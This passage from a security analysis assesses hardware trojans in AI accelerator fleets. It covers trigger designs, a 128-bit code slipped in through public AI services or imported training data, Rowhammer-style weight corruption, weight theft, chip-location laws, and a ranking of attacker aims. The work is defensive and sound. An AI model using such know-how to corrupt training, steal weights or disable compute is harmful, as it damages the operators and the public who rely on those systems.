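Counters behave differently, because they lose their count when the chip loses power. Suppose a time bomb needs six months of uninterrupted running and each chip restarts at random about once a month. The chance of a chip running for six months without a restart is e⁻⁶, or 0.25 per cent, so only about 250 of the 100,000 chips would do so from any given day. The rest would start counting again from zero, and the first failures would give the owner some warning. The regular power resets that Waksman and Sethumadhavan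 proposed would prevent such a counter from ever finishing if they came often enough.

External triggers are best suited to attacking a fleet of accelerators. A 128-bit code would almost never appear by accident in random data, and the attacker could choose when to send it. The attacker needs a way to deliver the code, but a public AI service accepts text from anyone, and even an isolated laboratory imports training data. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to screen imported data for content that could manipulate a model, but they admit that current screening fails against sophisticated attackers. This screening is also not designed to flag a harmless-looking string that does nothing except trigger a trojan.

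### Cheaper routes to the same payloads

Attackers might not bother with a trojan if they can corrupt a neural network on unmodified hardware. GPUHammer, an attack that University of Toronto researchers published in 2025, does this on an Nvidia A6000 GPU. It uses Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit floating-point weight from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. One such flip reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80 to 0.1 per cent.

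GPUThor (August 2026) and a demonstration by the security company Eclypsium (October 2026) are more recent attacks that also need no trojan. Someone with physical access can copy an entire neural network from the unencrypted traffic between a GPU and its host. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* gives the Hermes attack as an example. It also reports that more than 100 models on the sharing site Hugging Face contained malicious code in early 2024.

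RAND describes a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, and it lists bribery and extortion among the ways to steal model weights. An attacker can also use these methods at shorter notice than a hardware Trojan. A software flaw might be useful within days, while someone who alters a chip design has to wait for the factory to make the chip and the customer to install it in the right place. By then, the customer may have bought a different chip.

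However, owners can block many of the cheaper alternatives to a hardware trojan. To counter GPUHammer, Nvidia advised customers to turn on error-correcting memory, which slowed the workloads the Toronto group tested by up to 10 per cent. Encryption between chips blocks the Hermes attack. A company can also patch software or dismiss a dishonest employee, but it can't patch a trojan out of 100,000 chips, and replacing them could take years.

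Hardware trojans become more attractive to attackers as defenders close other routes. A typical company that still has unpatched servers would probably benefit more from spending on other defences than on trojan detection. But a compromised chip is one of the few remaining ways into a data centre built to the draft standard, with no outside connections and only signed software, so an attacker with $1 billion and several years might well consider using one.

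The strength of the sceptic's argument depends on the attacker's aim. GPUHammer is a direct substitute for an untargeted trojan that ruins a model's accuracy, at least where attacker and victim share a GPU. Software flaws are a good substitute for a trojan that lets one customer spy on another. But Rowhammer gives no obvious way to stop every chip in an isolated fleet at a chosen moment.

### Functions that the maker or the law puts in

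In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in advanced chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches, and argued that adding them would create a weakness hackers could exploit. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor.

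Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act that May to stop people smuggling AI chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would let officials verify a chip's location through inspections, company statements or signals from the chip itself. In the strictest version, a GPU would have to signal its location when it comes online.

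Timing such a signal puts an upper limit on how far away the chip is. If a reply takes t seconds to arrive and c is the speed of light, the distance can't be more than c × t / 2. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. A dishonest owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer unless the chip's identity key has leaked.

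The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements untested and possibly infeasible. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America, which takes the story from MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

The Chip Security Act might not require a change to any circuit. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic audits. The Commerce Department would choose among them and have up to a year after the act becomes law to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that a company could move smuggled chips before an inspection it knew was coming.

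By early December, the bill seemed close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. In November, it was one of three chip-security bills being considered for inclusion. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) relays a report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed a group of chip bills. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and on 3 December he agreed to attach three export-control bills. These are probably the three considered in November, but the final text was not yet public and Congress had not voted on it.

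Whether a function of this kind is a trojan depends on whose consent defines the term. A secret kill switch that the chip company adds is not a trojan under the narrower definition, which goes by the company's intentions, but it is one if the buyer's consent is what counts. A location check that a public law requires is not a trojan under either definition, even if the buyer objects to it, because it is not hidden.

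What a function can do matters more to a defender than what it is called. A location check that only reports a position can't halt a chip. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the system would verify that licence before the chip could connect. This would legally build a way to stop chips into the fleet, and an attacker who stole the licensing key or disabled the licensing service might be able to stop many chips without a trojan. Supporters could reasonably answer that a documented mechanism, unlike a trojan, is open to testing. The design of the licensing system would then matter as much as the circuit.

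### A ranking

The ranking below is based on how much harm each aim would cause, how much a trojan adds to what an attacker could do without one, and how many other things have to go right for the attack to succeed. Ranking by harm alone would put stolen weights or a corrupted training run first.

| Rank | Aim | Most relevant trojan class | Confidence in the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop a fleet | Functional, external trigger, inserted at design, in third-party IP or at the foundry | Moderate |
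| 2 | Change outputs or training | Functional and programmable, inserted at design or at the foundry | Low |
| 3 | Steal weights | Functional, leaking a key or bypassing memory protection, inserted at design or in third-party IP | Low |
| 4 | Take over a shared machine | Functional, triggered by a customer's program, inserted at design | Low |
| 5 | Degrade chips | Parametric, always-on, inserted at the foundry | Moderate |

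Trojans that stop a fleet rank first because they have the fewest requirements. The payload is tiny, the same circuit works whatever model the chip is running, and no data has to leave the building. Working prototypes on smaller chips have shown that each part is possible. The main doubt is whether a capable attacker would want to use up such a valuable trojan on a single stop.

Silent changes rank second because the harm could be widespread. Nobody has demonstrated a trojan that steers the training of a large language model, and if that proves impractical, silent changes should rank below theft. Theft ranks third because the attacker needs a way to get the stolen data out and has many other ways to steal a model. A convincing demonstration that a trojan could leak keys from a data-centre accelerator would be a good reason to rank theft higher.

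Taking over a shared machine ranks fourth for a company that owns its fleet. It should probably rank second for a cloud provider that rents machines to strangers, since the attacker already has a trigger and a connection. Degradation ranks last for both. A foundry can easily cause it and it is hard to trace, but the owner loses only part of the fleet's capacity and can replace it by buying more chips.

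On this ranking, functional trojans matter more than parametric ones, and external triggers matter more than counters or rare values. It is less clear which insertion phase matters most, because the first four aims are feasible at design and the first three are also feasible at the foundry. A buyer of finished accelerators can't inspect either phase properly. Testing samples for longer, restarting chips regularly and keeping some computing capacity on a second maker's chips would help against several of these trojans, even if the buyer doesn't know where they were inserted.
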